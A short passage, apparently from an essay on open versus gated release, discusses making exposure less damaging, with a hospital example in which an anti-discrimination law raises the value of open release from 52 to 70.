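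The last remedy is to make exposure less damaging. A bank can replace an account number, and a software company can fix the flaws that a published model can now find. Nobody can replace a diagnosis, but a law that bars employers from acting on it can reduce the harm. In the hospital example, a law that cut the harm from 80 to 50 would raise the value of open release from 52 to 70, slightly more than the 67.5 for gated access. The hospital should count on that reduction only if the law is already in force and likely to last as long as the records stay sensitive.
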